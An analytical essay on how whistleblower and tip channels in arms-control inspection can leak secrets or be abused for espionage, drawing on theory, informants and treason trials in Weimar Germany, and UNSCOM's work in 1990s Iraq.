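# Treaty whistleblower channels as routes for espionage and counterintelligence

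## How a treaty tip is handled and where information escapes

Arms-control treaties limit or ban particular weapons, and many of them assign an inspectorate to check that members comply. The inspectorate can be a standing organisation, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into bombs, or the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). It can also be a temporary commission like UNSCOM, which the UN Security Council created to disarm Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. No inspectorate can look everywhere, so all rely to some degree on tips, meaning information about a suspected violation from an insider, a government or anyone else. The reporting channel is the office, address or procedure that receives these tips. Secrets can leak out of the channel as well as into it, and some of its users have aims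 unrelated to the treaty.

In 1991 an Iraqi engineer defected and disclosed that much of Iraq's nuclear-weapons project had survived the wartime bombing. According to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*, he also described a vast assembly of calutrons, electromagnetic devices that were ready to enrich uranium to bomb grade. American analysts had discounted calutrons, which the United States had found slow and inefficient in the 1940s, and most experts were looking for centrifuges. IAEA inspectors had toured Iraq that April and May and reported about 98 pounds of weapons-grade material, all of it at the main research centre. Between June and September inspectors found two industrial-scale electromagnetic plants. In *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, Davis and Kay estimated that Iraq was 18 to 30 months away from having enough material for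 a bomb.

Publicity about a defector alarmed officials in Washington. "We didn't want Saddam to know this," one of them told the Los Angeles Times (1991). The official feared that the regime would put its remaining nuclear scientists under close surveillance, making it harder for American intelligence to contact them. The concern was about a spy agency's access to future sources rather than an inspectorate's.

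### What inspectors can see without a tip

Most inspection starts from declarations, in which states say what they hold and where. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how states without nuclear weapons declare all their nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors then measure it, check the layout of the buildings and keep the sites under surveillance. This works well for catching a state that diverts material from a declared plant, but poorly for finding undeclared plants. The older IAEA system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, including Iraq's.

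The IAEA depends heavily on tips about possible cheating that national intelligence agencies choose to give it. States have spies and "national technical means", the treaty term for their own satellites and other sensors. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, sees the two kinds of organisation as complementary: intelligence agencies are better at finding the first signs of cheating, while inspectorates have the legitimacy to visit the site and confirm or disprove the allegation. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) observed that information from third parties had become central to the IAEA's work. The provider decides when to share that information. The United States, for example, briefed the IAEA about a secret Syrian reactor in April 2008, seven months after the reactor was destroyed.

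Some treaties also let a member demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. These inspections usually come with managed access rules, which let inspectors look for the violation while the host protects unrelated secrets.

### From receipt to report

When a tip naming one hall at one plant arrives, very few people need to know about it. In *Secrets in Global Governance*, the political scientists Carnegie and Carson describe a typical case in which a national intelligence team briefs a handful of senior officials and any papers left behind go into a safe. The officials learn the allegation and which state brought it, though that state may withhold the identity of the original human source. An insider who writes in directly has no state to hide their identity. Hacking is also a risk, and one official told Carnegie and Carson that member states expect a few governments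 with strong cyber-espionage capabilities to get into some of his organisation's systems.

Analysts have to decide whether the tip is plausible and whether the source could have known it, which they can hardly do without learning something about the source. The usual way to limit this exposure is compartmentalization, which means splitting the information so that each person sees only the part their task requires. But withholding details about the source can make a tip harder to assess. In the Iraqi case, an analyst who received only the word "calutrons", with nothing about who had reported them, would have had decent grounds for dismissing the tip.

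Corroboration means checking a tip against independent evidence, such as satellite pictures, the state's own declarations, or what other governments have submitted. This step spreads information beyond the inspectorate, because a government asked for anything it has on a certain valley learns that somebody has mentioned the valley.

The inspectorate then puts questions to the accused state. The state may already have suspected that the inspectors had information, and the questions confirm it. A question about the hall reveals that the inspectors have heard of it, and a question that quotes a document reveals that they have the document. The state can then check its records to see who had access. The people who could have been the source make up the anonymity set, which shrinks as the question becomes more specific. Davis and Kay estimate that the Iraqi programme employed 7,000 scientists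 and 20,000 workers. Many of them could have known that Iraq was enriching uranium somehow, but only a dozen may have known what stood in a particular hall in a particular month.

The host learns still more from an inspection because it sees where the inspectors go first, and the inspectors see whatever is on the way there. Finally, the inspectorate writes its report. It can keep the full version for a few staff and circulate a redacted one. If the visit produced new evidence, the inspectorate can cite that and leave out the tip, which is about the best outcome a source can hope for. Whoever filed the tip also reads the report and learns how the inspectorate judged it.

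Corroborating a tip conflicts with keeping it secret, and good management can only reduce the conflict. Until it is tested, a tip is only an accusation, but nearly every test an inspectorate can run reveals part of it to someone new. The most convincing tests are questions and visits, and these reveal part of it to the one party with reason to punish the source.

### Insiders, spies and misuse

An insider who reports to a treaty body is informing an organisation that his or her own government accepted, about a matter on which that government promised to be open. A spy, by contrast, serves one foreign state and passes on whatever that state finds useful, including information about activities that no treaty forbids.

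Accused states have reasons to ignore this distinction, some of them reasonable. In both cases, the same kind of person carries the same secret out of the same building. The inspectorate's staff are mostly foreigners, and some of them may report to their own governments. The insider also may not go to the inspectorate. Iraqi defectors, for example, ended up in American custody, and their hosts wanted to reach the defectors' former colleagues. Negotiators have also done little to give honest insiders a separate legal standing. During the talks on the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a proposed "Rotblat clause", named after the physicist Joseph Rotblat, would have provided for reporting by citizens and protected those who reported, but the negotiators did not agree to it.

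States can also abuse the channel deliberately. A probing tip is one that a state files to learn, from the inspectorate's reaction, what the inspectorate already knows. Eager follow-up suggests that the subject was new to the inspectorate, and a lack of interest may suggest that it already knew a lot. A provoked inspection is one that a state brings about to collect intelligence unrelated to the treaty. The tip behind it may be true, which makes the abuse hard to prove. A fake channel is a reporting or recruitment channel secretly run by the side hunting for disloyal insiders. It can work without access to the inspectorate if insiders cannot tell the false address from the real one.

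The defences against probing and against fake channels conflict. If an inspectorate never responds to people who send tips, a state probing it learns little. But an honest insider also cannot tell whether a message reached a real inspectorate, and anyone running a fake channel relies on that uncertainty.

### The complaint that inspection is espionage

Suspicion of provoked inspections is as old as nuclear arms control. In June 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority over atomic energy, with controls in operation before the United States gave up its weapons. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, speaking for the Soviet Union, proposed a ban first and controls afterwards. *The politics of verification*, a Reagan-era chapter from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, sums up the Soviet view that checking on military activity without disarmament amounted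 to spying.

The Soviet Union had reason to see Western proposals for openness as espionage. In 1955 President Eisenhower offered "Open Skies", under which each side's aircraft could photograph the other's territory freely. His government feared a surprise attack, but it was also short of accurate target data for a nuclear strike on the Soviet Union, which the flights would have supplied. According to SIPRI's chapter, data that one office uses to confirm compliance can help another aim missiles. Three decades after Eisenhower's offer, a Soviet military journal was still describing NATO's proposals for more openness as "legitimized espionage".

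Americans were less keen on reciprocity than their proposals implied. One historical count found that 20 of 22 American verification proposals involved intrusive monitoring, compared with 6 of 9 Soviet ones. Yet when a senator doubted that the United States would want communists in its defence plants, the former CIA director William Colby agreed that Lockheed might not enjoy "Soviet colonels walking through their secret skunk works". Each side also made offers that it expected the other to refuse, so the proposals are a poor guide to what either feared. The fear still affected what they could agree on. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a nuclear test ban and Washington asked for seven. The two sides had other differences too, and that year's treaty did not cover underground tests, which were the kind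 that needed inspectors.

### Coe and Vaynman: when proof of compliance is too dangerous to give

Coe and Vaynman (2019) turned the complaint into a theory in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Two states in an arms race could usually save money by agreeing on limits, but they seldom do. Fear of cheating cannot by itself explain this, because a state can always prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect, so inspection must have drawbacks of its own.

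In their model, two states bargain in each period over how to divide disputed goods. One state might arm, and the other watches. The watcher can make an offer or take a costly action, such as war, sanctions or an arms build-up. The other state chooses whether to open itself to monitoring, answers the offer, and then decides whether to try to arm, which costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt succeeds, everyone sees the new weapons immediately. If it fails, the watcher detects it with probability τ, which is higher when the state is open. Opening may also give the watcher an advantage in a later conflict.

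A deal has to pass two tests. Coe and Vaynman call the first the transparency requirement:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − P) − k

S is the surplus the deal saves, W is what the cheat can expect once armed, P is what it gets under punishment, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the reward for good behaviour multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is the temptation to cheat. If λ is 0.1 and monitors catch half of all failed attempts, a cheat loses the reward with probability 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 55 per cent, and better monitoring raises that probability.

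The second test, the security requirement, is that the watcher must not gain such an advantage from what it sees that it would rather attack or out-arm the inspected state than keep the deal. If monitoring gave no such advantage, the two sides could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat, by adding monitoring until it sufficed. When monitoring does give an advantage, a deal that relies on inspection is possible only if the inspected state can safely accept the least monitoring that would reassure the watcher, and often it cannot.

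Coe and Vaynman add in an appendix that, in the model's no-deal case, a state refuses monitoring only to protect its position in a conflict. It has nothing to conceal, since everybody already expects it to arm. Refusing monitoring is therefore weaker evidence of a violation than it seems.

The evidence comes from three settings. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships by treaty without inspectors, because battleships took years to build and spies could easily count them. Limits on armies and air forces did require inspectors, because conscripts and civil aircraft could change roles quickly, and Britain refused to accept them. The Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how far its stocks had run down, which its First Lord called the "bareness of the cupboard". In the 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for a ban on intermediate-range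 missiles, then concluded that it could not accept them itself. The 1987 treaty became possible after negotiators narrowed access to production plants and American designers found a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving a plant was banned without revealing the details of permitted missiles. In Iraq, the third setting, Saddam Hussein depended for his survival on the places inspectors most needed to see, his palaces and the offices of his security service.

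Of these cases, the missile treaty probably supports the theory best, because much the same two parties failed and then succeeded as their estimate of the danger changed. Iraq fits less well. Coe and Vaynman argue that without the danger to the regime, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections, yet they also report that it planned to restart its weapons programmes once sanctions ended, which seems like a second reason to refuse. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, however, puts willingness to make any deal at all ahead of the problem of checking one without espionage. Vaynman's own 2026 book, *Enemies in Agreement*, as New Books Network summarises it, finds that uncertainty from domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make agreements possible.

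In the model, monitoring can miss cheating but never raises a false alarm. That assumption matters particularly for tips, because hostile states can feed false reports into a tip channel. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would change little, but that deals become harder to sustain as the rate climbs. One remedy suggested by the model is a neutral third party that looks at everything and reveals only whether the state has complied. This works only if both sides believe that nobody has penetrated the third party, and the United States reportedly penetrated UNSCOM.

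### Carnegie and Carson: when accusation is too dangerous to make

Coe and Vaynman write about secrets that escape from the inspected state, but the accuser's secrets can escape too, which leads to the disclosure dilemma. A state that knows of a violation may want to expose it, for what Carnegie and Carson call the incrimination benefit. Exposure also lets others change their behaviour in ways that hurt the accuser, which they call the adaptation cost. The dilemma exists only when both are present. When Germany released drone photographs of mass graves in the former Yugoslavia, Serbian leaders were able to go back and scatter the evidence. A target that learns its telephone is tapped changes telephones. If the source is a person, that person may be expelled, imprisoned or killed.

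Removing the sensitive details seldom helps, because inspectors often need them to check the claim, and without them an accusation from an interested party sounds like propaganda. Sharing the details only with close allies does not help much either. The United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence, but it may need the votes of Ghana and Estonia on the IAEA's Board of Governors.

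Carnegie and Carson propose an international body that receives secret intelligence, tests it, and releases only a conclusion. States will use the body if they believe that it can protect what it receives and that its judgements are technical and unbiased. Its secrecy need not be perfect, because merely lowering the adaptation cost will lead states to share some tips they would otherwise have withheld. For example, after the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal adopted rules to protect confidential material, American officials gave it intelligence that helped to indict Slobodan Milošević.

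The main statistical evidence concerns the IAEA. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson 2019) combines new data on intelligence disclosures to the agency with the full set of known proliferation cases, and finds that stronger protection of intelligence led to more sharing and fewer suspected nuclear facilities. The first result fits the theory closely. The second is harder to interpret, because the shock of Iraq's hidden programme also led governments to strengthen nuclear inspection in other ways. Interviews for the study point to few leaks, but the interviewees include people who run the vaults, and they may never learn of a successful theft.

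The theory also assumes that a state comes forward because it wants the rules to hold. On this account, a state that would rather see the treaty fail has no incentive to share what it knows, so it keeps quiet. This overlooks the probing tip, which a hostile state can gain from sending. Even friendly states choose which violations to report, and Carnegie and Carson grant that a confidentiality system cannot change that. A more secure system may well bring an inspectorate more tips while leaving a few well-informed governments to decide whom it investigates.

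## Germany after Versailles: informants, a diverted report and treason law

The Allied officers who inspected Germany after the First World War got some of their tips from individual Germans. These informants had no foreign government to vouch for them or withhold their names, and German judges held that the treaty they were helping to enforce did not protect them.

### The limits and the inspectors

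The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned an air force and paramilitary organisations. The army, known as the Reichswehr, thought this left the country unable to defend itself and soon began to evade the limits. Its leaders told the cabinet about some of the evasion and hid the rest, according to Tscheu (2026), in *Law, Foreign Policy, and the Question of Anti-Republicanism*. The cabinets of the later 1920s increasingly supported the evasion, though never officially. At least in the early years, a German who found a hidden store of rifles could believe in good faith that the government would want to know.

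The Allies checked on the Germans through the Inter-Allied Military Commission of Control, whose officers visited barracks and factories and asked for files. They needed tips to find hidden stores, and some Germans supplied them. Most of the surviving names are of people whom the state or the nationalist underground accused of informing. The record is lopsided because informants whom nobody suspected were not tried or killed for it, and so rarely appear.

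### Maria Sandmayer asks where to report

In 1920 a 19-year-old cook named Maria Sandmayer (also spelled Sandmayr) left her job on a count's estate near Augsburg, in Bavaria. The count had treated her badly, and she knew that he was storing arms for local nationalist militants. *In Vehmic Courts*, Merl's article for a student radio station, reports that he kept more than 80 rifles in a closet and some cannon in a granary. On 23 September she walked into a printing press and asked where she could report illegal weapons.

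She wanted to tell the German police about a crime under German law, since Berlin had by then banned the paramilitary units and most private guns. Nothing in Merl's account suggests that she had the Allied commission in mind. The people at the press instead sent her to Alfred Zeller, a leader of the civil defence. The government had set up this force as a more obedient substitute for the Freikorps, the nationalist volunteer units that had fought the left after the war. Merl writes that in practice the civil defence was little more than a front for the Freikorps.

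Zeller listened and promised to investigate. A few days later he boasted at a civil-defence gathering that he had tricked a young woman from the village of Odelzhausen into reporting a cache to him rather than to the police. One of those present, Hans Schweighart, worked out who she was. On 5 October he and two others stopped her on her way home and ordered her into their car, supposedly to answer questions about the cache. They drove to a forest, where one of them, Hermann Berchtold, strangled her. Two teenagers found the body the next day, with a note accusing her of betraying the fatherland. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 1925, and Berchtold faced no consequences when he openly admitted the killing in 1931. No court ever tried the men, so how Zeller's boast led to her abduction is less certain than the murder itself.

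Merl adds that the promise of a reward encouraged her, but does not say who made it. The authorities were publicly appealing for people to hand in their weapons that year, including through an official poster, Staatsarchiv München's *Liefert die Waffen ab!* (1920), but the archive's description of it mentions no money. It is unclear whether she had seen a reward notice.

Sandmayer did not know the right address, so she asked a stranger, and her report went to friends of the people she was reporting. Zeller's office was not a fake channel of the kind that security services now build on purpose. Zeller apparently did not have to give her name, because very few people would fit the description "a young woman from Odelzhausen" who knew about the count's guns. Twelve days after she made her report, she was dead. Secure files and careful corroboration would have made no difference, because the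 tip never reached anyone who might have used them.

Germans called such killings Feme murders, after medieval secret courts. A parliamentary inquiry in 1926 defined them as attacks by an organisation on members, former members or outsiders whose behaviour it considered treacherous. Unlike Sandmayer, most of the victims belonged to the groups that killed them, but her offence was not unusual. In July 1920 Freikorps men shot Willi Schmidt, whom they suspected of trying to reveal an arms cache. That year Hans Dobner, a former soldier, survived an attempt on his life after he tried to sell the authorities information about another cache. In June 1921 a gunman killed Karl Gareis, a member of the Bavarian parliament who had told parliament about the civil defence's hidden weapons. The police never solved the case. The official count was around two dozen Feme murders nationwide, but other estimates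 run into the hundreds.

The people who guarded these secrets were not reliably loyal to the government either. In September 1923 regiments of the "Black Reichswehr", a secret army outside the treaty limit, gathered in and around Berlin to overthrow the government. Sauer recounts in *Die »Schwarze Reichswehr« und der geplante »Marsch auf Berlin«* that their plans called for special squads to pull ministers out of bed at night and shoot them. A person who informed on such units might well have been helping the republic, and some officials in Berlin recognised this.

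### The report of 1925 and its secret annexes

By the winter of 1924 the commission's inspections had become a contest over access. General Walch, the commission's president, and his fellow officers described this in a report dated 15 February 1925. The Allies used the report as the basis for a note listing the breaches Germany had to correct before Allied troops would leave Cologne.

The Shannon News, a New Zealand newspaper, printed long extracts in *Automatic Explosion Threat* (1925). At Potsdam the inspectors waited eight hours to enter premises beside a cavalry barracks because their hosts said they could not find the tenant, although the officers could see war material from outside. German officials also complained that the commission asked for too many files. They wanted it to give the number and date of each document in advance, and they would then find out whether the document existed.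 The officers tested this twice. They first offered to name a single document and only confirm, in their own presence, whether it existed, but the Germans refused. In the other test, they supplied a number and date and received the document, but the Germans asked for it back when the officers had scarcely begun to read.

The proposed rule would have made the commission reveal what it knew whenever it requested a file, and its best-informed requests would have been the most dangerous to its sources. The German side may have wanted only to obstruct, however.

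Walch's report contained strong circumstantial evidence of cheating, with the more specific evidence in annexes. *Germany's Rifle Stores* (Evening Star, 1925) reports that the annexes were "understood" to be secret because publication would have compromised Germans who had denounced violations to the commission. This is hearsay about the commission's motive, and the newspaper's summary is somewhat sensational elsewhere. It says inspectors approaching depots were often told that the doors were mined, whereas the extracts in the Shannon News mention one such hint, at Potsdam. Still, the explanation is plausible. Because the annexes were secret, readers of the public part had to take a good deal on trust from the officers of Germany's recent enemies.

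The commission could be open about what its own officers had seen. The most important discovery was at a factory in Wittenau, on the edge of Berlin, where inspectors found 113,000 rough castings for rifle barrels, 17,000 for machine-gun barrels, 10,000 finished pistol barrels and about a hundred cases of tools for making weapons. After the inspectors sealed the doors, somebody removed material through the windows.

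### The man convicted for Wittenau

In December 1925 the German supreme court, the Reichsgericht in Leipzig, convicted Walter Bullerjahn, a former works official, of betraying secrets to the commission for money. After a trial behind closed doors, it sentenced him to fifteen years' penal servitude. A cable that week, Hawera Star's *High Treason* (1925), reported that his information had led to an inspection of the works at Wittenau, with serious political consequences. This inspection very probably produced the find in Walch's report, since the place and date match closely.

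The court had relied heavily on a witness it heard in secret, who was identified in 1928 as Baron von Gontard, the director of the works where Bullerjahn had been employed. *German Dreyfus* (Auckland Star, 1933) reported that Gontard had told the prosecutor he had heard from British members of the commission that Bullerjahn had given away the hidden arms. Paul Levi, a lawyer and member of the Reichstag, said publicly that the court had condemned a man on hearsay. Bullerjahn's mother campaigned for years and once confronted Gontard outside a church at his daughter's wedding. The court reopened the case, heard Gontard in public, found that his account conflicted with his earlier evidence, and acquitted Bullerjahn, who had served six years.

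The court in 1925 believed that a tip had led the inspectors to Wittenau. Bullerjahn's acquittal does not refute this, since someone else may have talked. It remains unclear how his name came up. If Gontard was telling the truth, members of the inspectorate had discussed their source with the head of the firm they had just caught, and no secret annex could have made up for that. If he was not, then an inspection of the right building was enough to start a search for a traitor, which ended in the conviction of an innocent man who was one of the possible sources. An inspectorate can put its source's colleagues in danger even if it protects the source perfectly.

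### How exposing a violation became treason

Prosecutors could use two laws, both older than the republic. Section 92 of the criminal code punished the publication of news that had to stay secret from other governments for the "good of the Reich". The Espionage Act of 1914 covered military secrets more broadly. Penalties ranged from six months' confinement in a fortress, which political offenders regarded as almost honourable, to fifteen years in a harsh penal prison.

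Neither statute defined the "good of the Reich". The Reichsgericht had ruled in 1884 that what counted as the good of the Reich was a question of fact, not law, and in practice the judges asked the government of the day. The Foreign Office advised on whether a publication endangered Germany abroad, and the army ministry advised on whether it was accurate. A true article could be treason because it gave away a secret, and a false one could be treason because foreign governments might believe it.

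The obvious defence was that Germany had accepted the Treaty of Versailles, so exposing a breach of it could not be a crime. The court answered that the treaty bound states, not their citizens, and most German jurists agreed. Walther Schücking, who became the first German judge at the Permanent Court of International Justice, argued unsuccessfully in an opinion submitted in 1928 that the treaty overrode German criminal law. On the court's reading, Germany owed its duty to disarm to other states, and the treaty gave no rights to a citizen who reported a breach to an inspectorate.

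Tscheu follows the law through four trials of journalists. The first took place in 1922 before the Munich People's Court, a Bavarian special court originally meant to sentence putschists quickly. Felix Fechenbach, a former secretary to Bavaria's first republican premier, had passed information about paramilitary groups to the foreign press and to a London-based news agency. The presiding judge called a conservative historian, Friedrich Thimme, as an expert, expecting him to condemn Fechenbach. Thimme instead testified that some of the reports had helped Germany, because they exposed groups that were plotting Bavarian separation with French support. The court still gave Fechenbach five years for these reports. The Bavarian government later pardoned him under pressure from Berlin, on condition that Adolf Hitler be pardoned at the same time.

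The chief Reich prosecutor, Ludwig Ebermayer, had taken a much narrower view earlier that year. In his opinion, revealing a hidden arms depot was treason only if the report implied that the German authorities favoured or tolerated the depot. He argued that Germany's true interest lay in fulfilling the treaty as completely as it could, and that prosecuting people for such disclosures did more damage than the disclosures did, because it suggested that the government wanted to hide something. This position was fairly liberal for its time and would have protected Sandmayer. But the more deeply the state was involved in a violation, the more likely it was that exposing the violation would be a crime under Ebermayer's test.

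French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr in January 1923, and Ebermayer abandoned his restraint in the crisis that followed. Walter Oehme had written in a newsletter about nationalist recruiting and war fever, and had told the same news agency about a secret meeting on a new force for the eastern border. In August the Reichsgericht sentenced him to one year in prison. His reports acknowledged that the government was trying to control the nationalists, but the judges thought this made things worse, because a government too weak to succeed would not reassure foreign powers. They also declared his reports untrue, apparently on the word of the two ministries' experts. Yet the army minister and the Prussian interior minister had secretly agreed that January to coordinate on border defence, so Oehme was probably closer to the truth than the judgment allowed. The republican press did not object,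 and one prominent liberal journalist praised the judges for the trouble they had taken.

The third case began in March 1925, when a pontoon ferry sank in the river Weser during an army exercise and eighty soldiers drowned. Berthold Jacob, writing in a pacifist paper edited by Friedrich Küster, claimed that many of the dead were temporary volunteers whom the army had taken on in breach of the 100,000 limit. Walch's report contained the same general charge, that young men were serving illegally for about two months at a time. The court found Jacob's particular claims false and, in 1928, sentenced him and Küster to nine months in a fortress, but an amnesty spared them from serving the sentence.

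One exchange in that trial resembled the Sandmayer case. The judges faulted the defendants for going to the newspapers without first informing the authorities. Their lawyers replied that the army ministry never responded to such reports. The minister, Wilhelm Groener, privately conceded that this had been a problem under his predecessor, when the ministry and the troops were working against each other and "it was always unclear to which body the complaint should be addressed". The court rejected the lawyers' argument because neither defendant had tried to inform the authorities.

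The last and most famous trial followed a March 1929 article in the weekly *Die Weltbühne*, in which Walter Kreiser accused the Reichswehr of secretly building an air force and working with the Red Army. In November 1931 the Reichsgericht sentenced Kreiser and his editor, Carl von Ossietzky, to eighteen months each. Kreiser fled to France, where he published accounts of the secret trial. Ossietzky went to prison in May 1932, was released under an amnesty that December, and later received the Nobel Peace Prize. His daughter tried to have the case reopened around 1990, arguing, among other things, that the French army had known the facts all along, but the German courts refused.

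### The Foreign Office and the cost of a trial

Contemporary critics spoke of more than 600 treason convictions in a single year. Ebermayer replied that 600 was the number of pending cases of every kind of treason, including military espionage, and that there had been four convictions that year. Prosecutors had to open a case whenever anyone filed a complaint, however weak. During the republic, the Reichsgericht convicted journalists of treason in only eleven cases, most of them against writers with communist connections. Fechenbach's case is not among the eleven because a Bavarian court tried him. Dividing eleven by 600 would not give a conviction rate, since the first figure covers only journalists over many years and the second covers all treason cases in one year.

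Many cases never came to trial because the German Foreign Office disliked public hearings even more than it disliked the pacifist papers. Tscheu found letters in which Ebermayer, the justice ministry and the Foreign Office agreed to drag investigations out until the public lost interest or parliament passed one of its regular amnesties. In 1925 they suspended all pending cases to avoid disturbing the negotiations over the Locarno treaties, which were meant to reconcile Germany with its western neighbours. The diplomats worried mainly about French and Belgian voters, since Allied governments already knew about most of the rearmament and tolerated some of it.

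Ebermayer argued in 1922 that punishing a leaker shows there was something to leak, and Walch's officers drew the same inference in 1925. They noted that German courts had passed heavy sentences on people suspected of revealing depots, and thought this hard to explain if Germany believed it was complying. After the *Weltbühne* verdict, the New York Evening Post argued that the court had in effect confirmed the story about the air force. An inspectorate can learn something from such prosecutions, but less than these observers implied, because the same judges also convicted people for reports the judges considered false.

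### Were the judges enemies of the republic?

From the 1960s on, historians such as Heinrich Hannover and Elisabeth Hannover-Drück presented these trials as the work of a judiciary that rejected the republic and sided with the army. They had plenty of evidence, since the revolution had left the emperor's judges in their posts and courts treated right-wing offenders far more gently than left-wing ones. Walch's report had already contrasted the harsh treatment of informants with the lenient treatment of associations that were breaking the treaty.

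Tscheu accepts that the judiciary shares the blame for the republic's fall and regards the Fechenbach case as plainly biased, but she objects to treating the Reichsgericht's treason judgments as further examples of that bias. The court's reasoning changed with official foreign policy. It hardened during the Ruhr crisis, and in 1928, when Gustav Stresemann was pursuing reconciliation as foreign minister, it followed the Foreign Office's expert. Army records from 1928 show that until then no pacifist writer had gone on trial against the Foreign Office's wishes. The judges openly preferred the army's opinion only in the *Weltbühne* case, after Stresemann's death. Tscheu argues that the older historians started from that trial and interpreted the earlier ones in light of it.

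She is persuasive about the court's motives, but less so when she suggests that the few convictions, mild sentences and frequent amnesties had little lasting deterrent effect. Her evidence includes a remark by Jacob, who published despite the risk, that he was unconcerned about prosecution. Anyone who kept quiet out of fear would not appear in the files. The mild sentences were also those given to journalists, who received eighteen months in a fortress on average, whereas Bullerjahn, whom the same court believed to have gone directly to the inspectors, got fifteen years of penal servitude.

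For an insider deciding whether to report, her account is in some ways the more discouraging of the two. On her reading, replacing reactionary judges would not have solved the problem, because the court was largely following elected governments, including those that wanted peace with France, and much of the republican press went along with it. The Allies also did little for the people who had helped their inspectors. In 1926 Germany and France agreed on an amnesty for offences committed during the occupation of the Rhineland, but, with French consent, it excluded treason and espionage. The Reichsgericht cited that agreement two years later to show that Germany was free to prosecute.

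## Iraq in the 1990s: eavesdropping through UN inspections

The Allied officers who inspected Germany belonged openly to the armies that had beaten it. The inspectors who entered Iraq in 1991 worked for the United Nations, but most were still paid by national governments, some of which wanted information about Iraq unrelated to disarmament.

### A commission on loan

In April 1991, Security Council resolution 687 required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and any missile with a range above 150 kilometres. The Council created UNSCOM to find these weapons and see them destroyed, and left the nuclear programme to the IAEA. It also made Iraq's right to export oil depend on disarmament, so Iraq had much to gain from appearing to have disarmed. Rolf Ekéus, a Swedish diplomat, ran UNSCOM until mid-1997, when the Australian Richard Butler took over.

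More than 7,000 inspectors served over seven years, according to *The Case of the Spies Without a Country* (Weiner, 1999). Few of them were UN employees. In his *Yale-UN Oral History Interview* (2001), UNSCOM spokesman Buchanan said that the UN paid the secretaries, accountants and travel clerks, while governments supplied and paid the professional staff. Buchanan himself came through the British Foreign Office, which paid his salary. An inspector from the British army stayed on army pay and received about $100 a day from the UN for hotels and other local costs.

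Governments also supplied most of what UNSCOM knew. TIME magazine reported in January 1999 that the commission never had an intelligence section. The US Air Force lent it a U-2 spy plane, American satellites provided photographs, and Butler counted about 40 other contributing countries. Russia sent a senior KGB officer who had previously served in New York. UNSCOM's small office for studying this information depended on what others chose to send. It was called the Information Assessment Unit because, Buchanan said, the word "intelligence" implied something illegitimate. *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack* (The Washington Post, 1992) reported that by June 1992 the inspectors were running out of leads, and that their successes had always started with something like a defector's tip or a satellite photograph.

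### Hussein Kamel in Amman

The most important defector was Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run Iraq's weapons industries. He fled to Jordan in August 1995 after a family quarrel. The journalist Robin Wright told the American broadcaster PBS that until then, many inspectors had thought Iraq had surrendered most of its weapons.

Ekéus met Kamel in Amman on the evening of 22 August, with Maurizio Zifferero of the IAEA and Nikita Smidovich of UNSCOM, who took notes. Kamel told them that Iraq had destroyed all its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its missiles on his orders. According to UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995), he said that blueprints, microfiches and production moulds remained, and that the Special Guards were hiding two Russian missile launchers in the same place as computer disks about the nuclear programme. He also said that staff had taken documents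 home as instructed, and predicted "a new war of searches".

The inspectors revealed a good deal of what they knew through their questions. Ekéus brought a diagram of the biological programme. When Kamel said there had been a few biological missile warheads, Ekéus suggested 25, and Kamel agreed. Such an answer is poor corroboration because the inspector supplied it.

Zifferero used the meeting to check an earlier tip. That April the IAEA had received a fax of the first page of a letter to Kamel, supposedly written by a member of a secret committee. Kamel said it was a forgery, full of mistakes, and thought it might be Egyptian rather than Iraqi. Zifferero said the IAEA had reached the same conclusion. Somebody had evidently tried to plant false evidence on the agency.

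Iraq could not know what Kamel would say, so it tried to reveal evidence before he did. His colleagues had been moving truckloads of weapons documents between hiding places since 1991. They burned about a quarter of them, then took the rest to his chicken farm. An hour or so before Ekéus was due to leave Baghdad for Amman, an Iraqi official invited him to see what Iraq claimed to have found there. The inspectors noticed pebbles among the dust on the boxes, as if someone had thrown dirt over them. Kamel told Ekéus that the story about his farm was a joke. His defection had led Iraq to release a large amount of evidence before the inspectors had asked him anything.

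Kamel returned to Iraq in February 1996, apparently with a promise of a pardon, and took with him whatever he had learned from the inspectors' questions. Members of his clan killed him soon afterwards.

Later evidence suggests that he was broadly right about the weapons, but the inspectors paid more attention to what his defection revealed about Iraq's concealment efforts. Most of the concealment was done by the Special Republican Guard and the Special Security Organization, which also protected Saddam. UNSCOM therefore had a sound reason to investigate Saddam's bodyguards, as did any government that wanted him dead or deposed.

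### Scanners in backpacks, 1996–97

Between January and March 1999, American newspapers revealed three listening operations, which many accounts treat as one. The operations used different equipment and served different organizations.

The earliest eavesdropping operation was UNSCOM's own. Scott Ritter, an American, came up with the idea. He had joined the commission in September 1991, just after leaving the Marine Corps, where he was an intelligence officer (Ritter 1998, *Yale-UN Oral History*). On a trip to Israel in 1995, he asked Israeli intelligence for commercial scanners and recorders that inspectors could carry. Ekéus approved the plan in 1996. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman 1999) describes how the inspectors mapped the frequencies that the security units used. They then recorded the traffic of the two guard organisations, Saddam's secretary's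 office and the directorate that dealt with the inspectors.

Much of this traffic was in code and all of it was in Arabic, so UNSCOM had the recordings carried by hand to Britain, Israel and the United States. The Israeli signals agency, Unit 8200, returned complete transcripts. The recordings included warnings that inspectors were on their way and orders to hide forbidden material. The inspectors never heard these warnings in time to act on them, but the transcripts helped them understand how Iraq hid the material.

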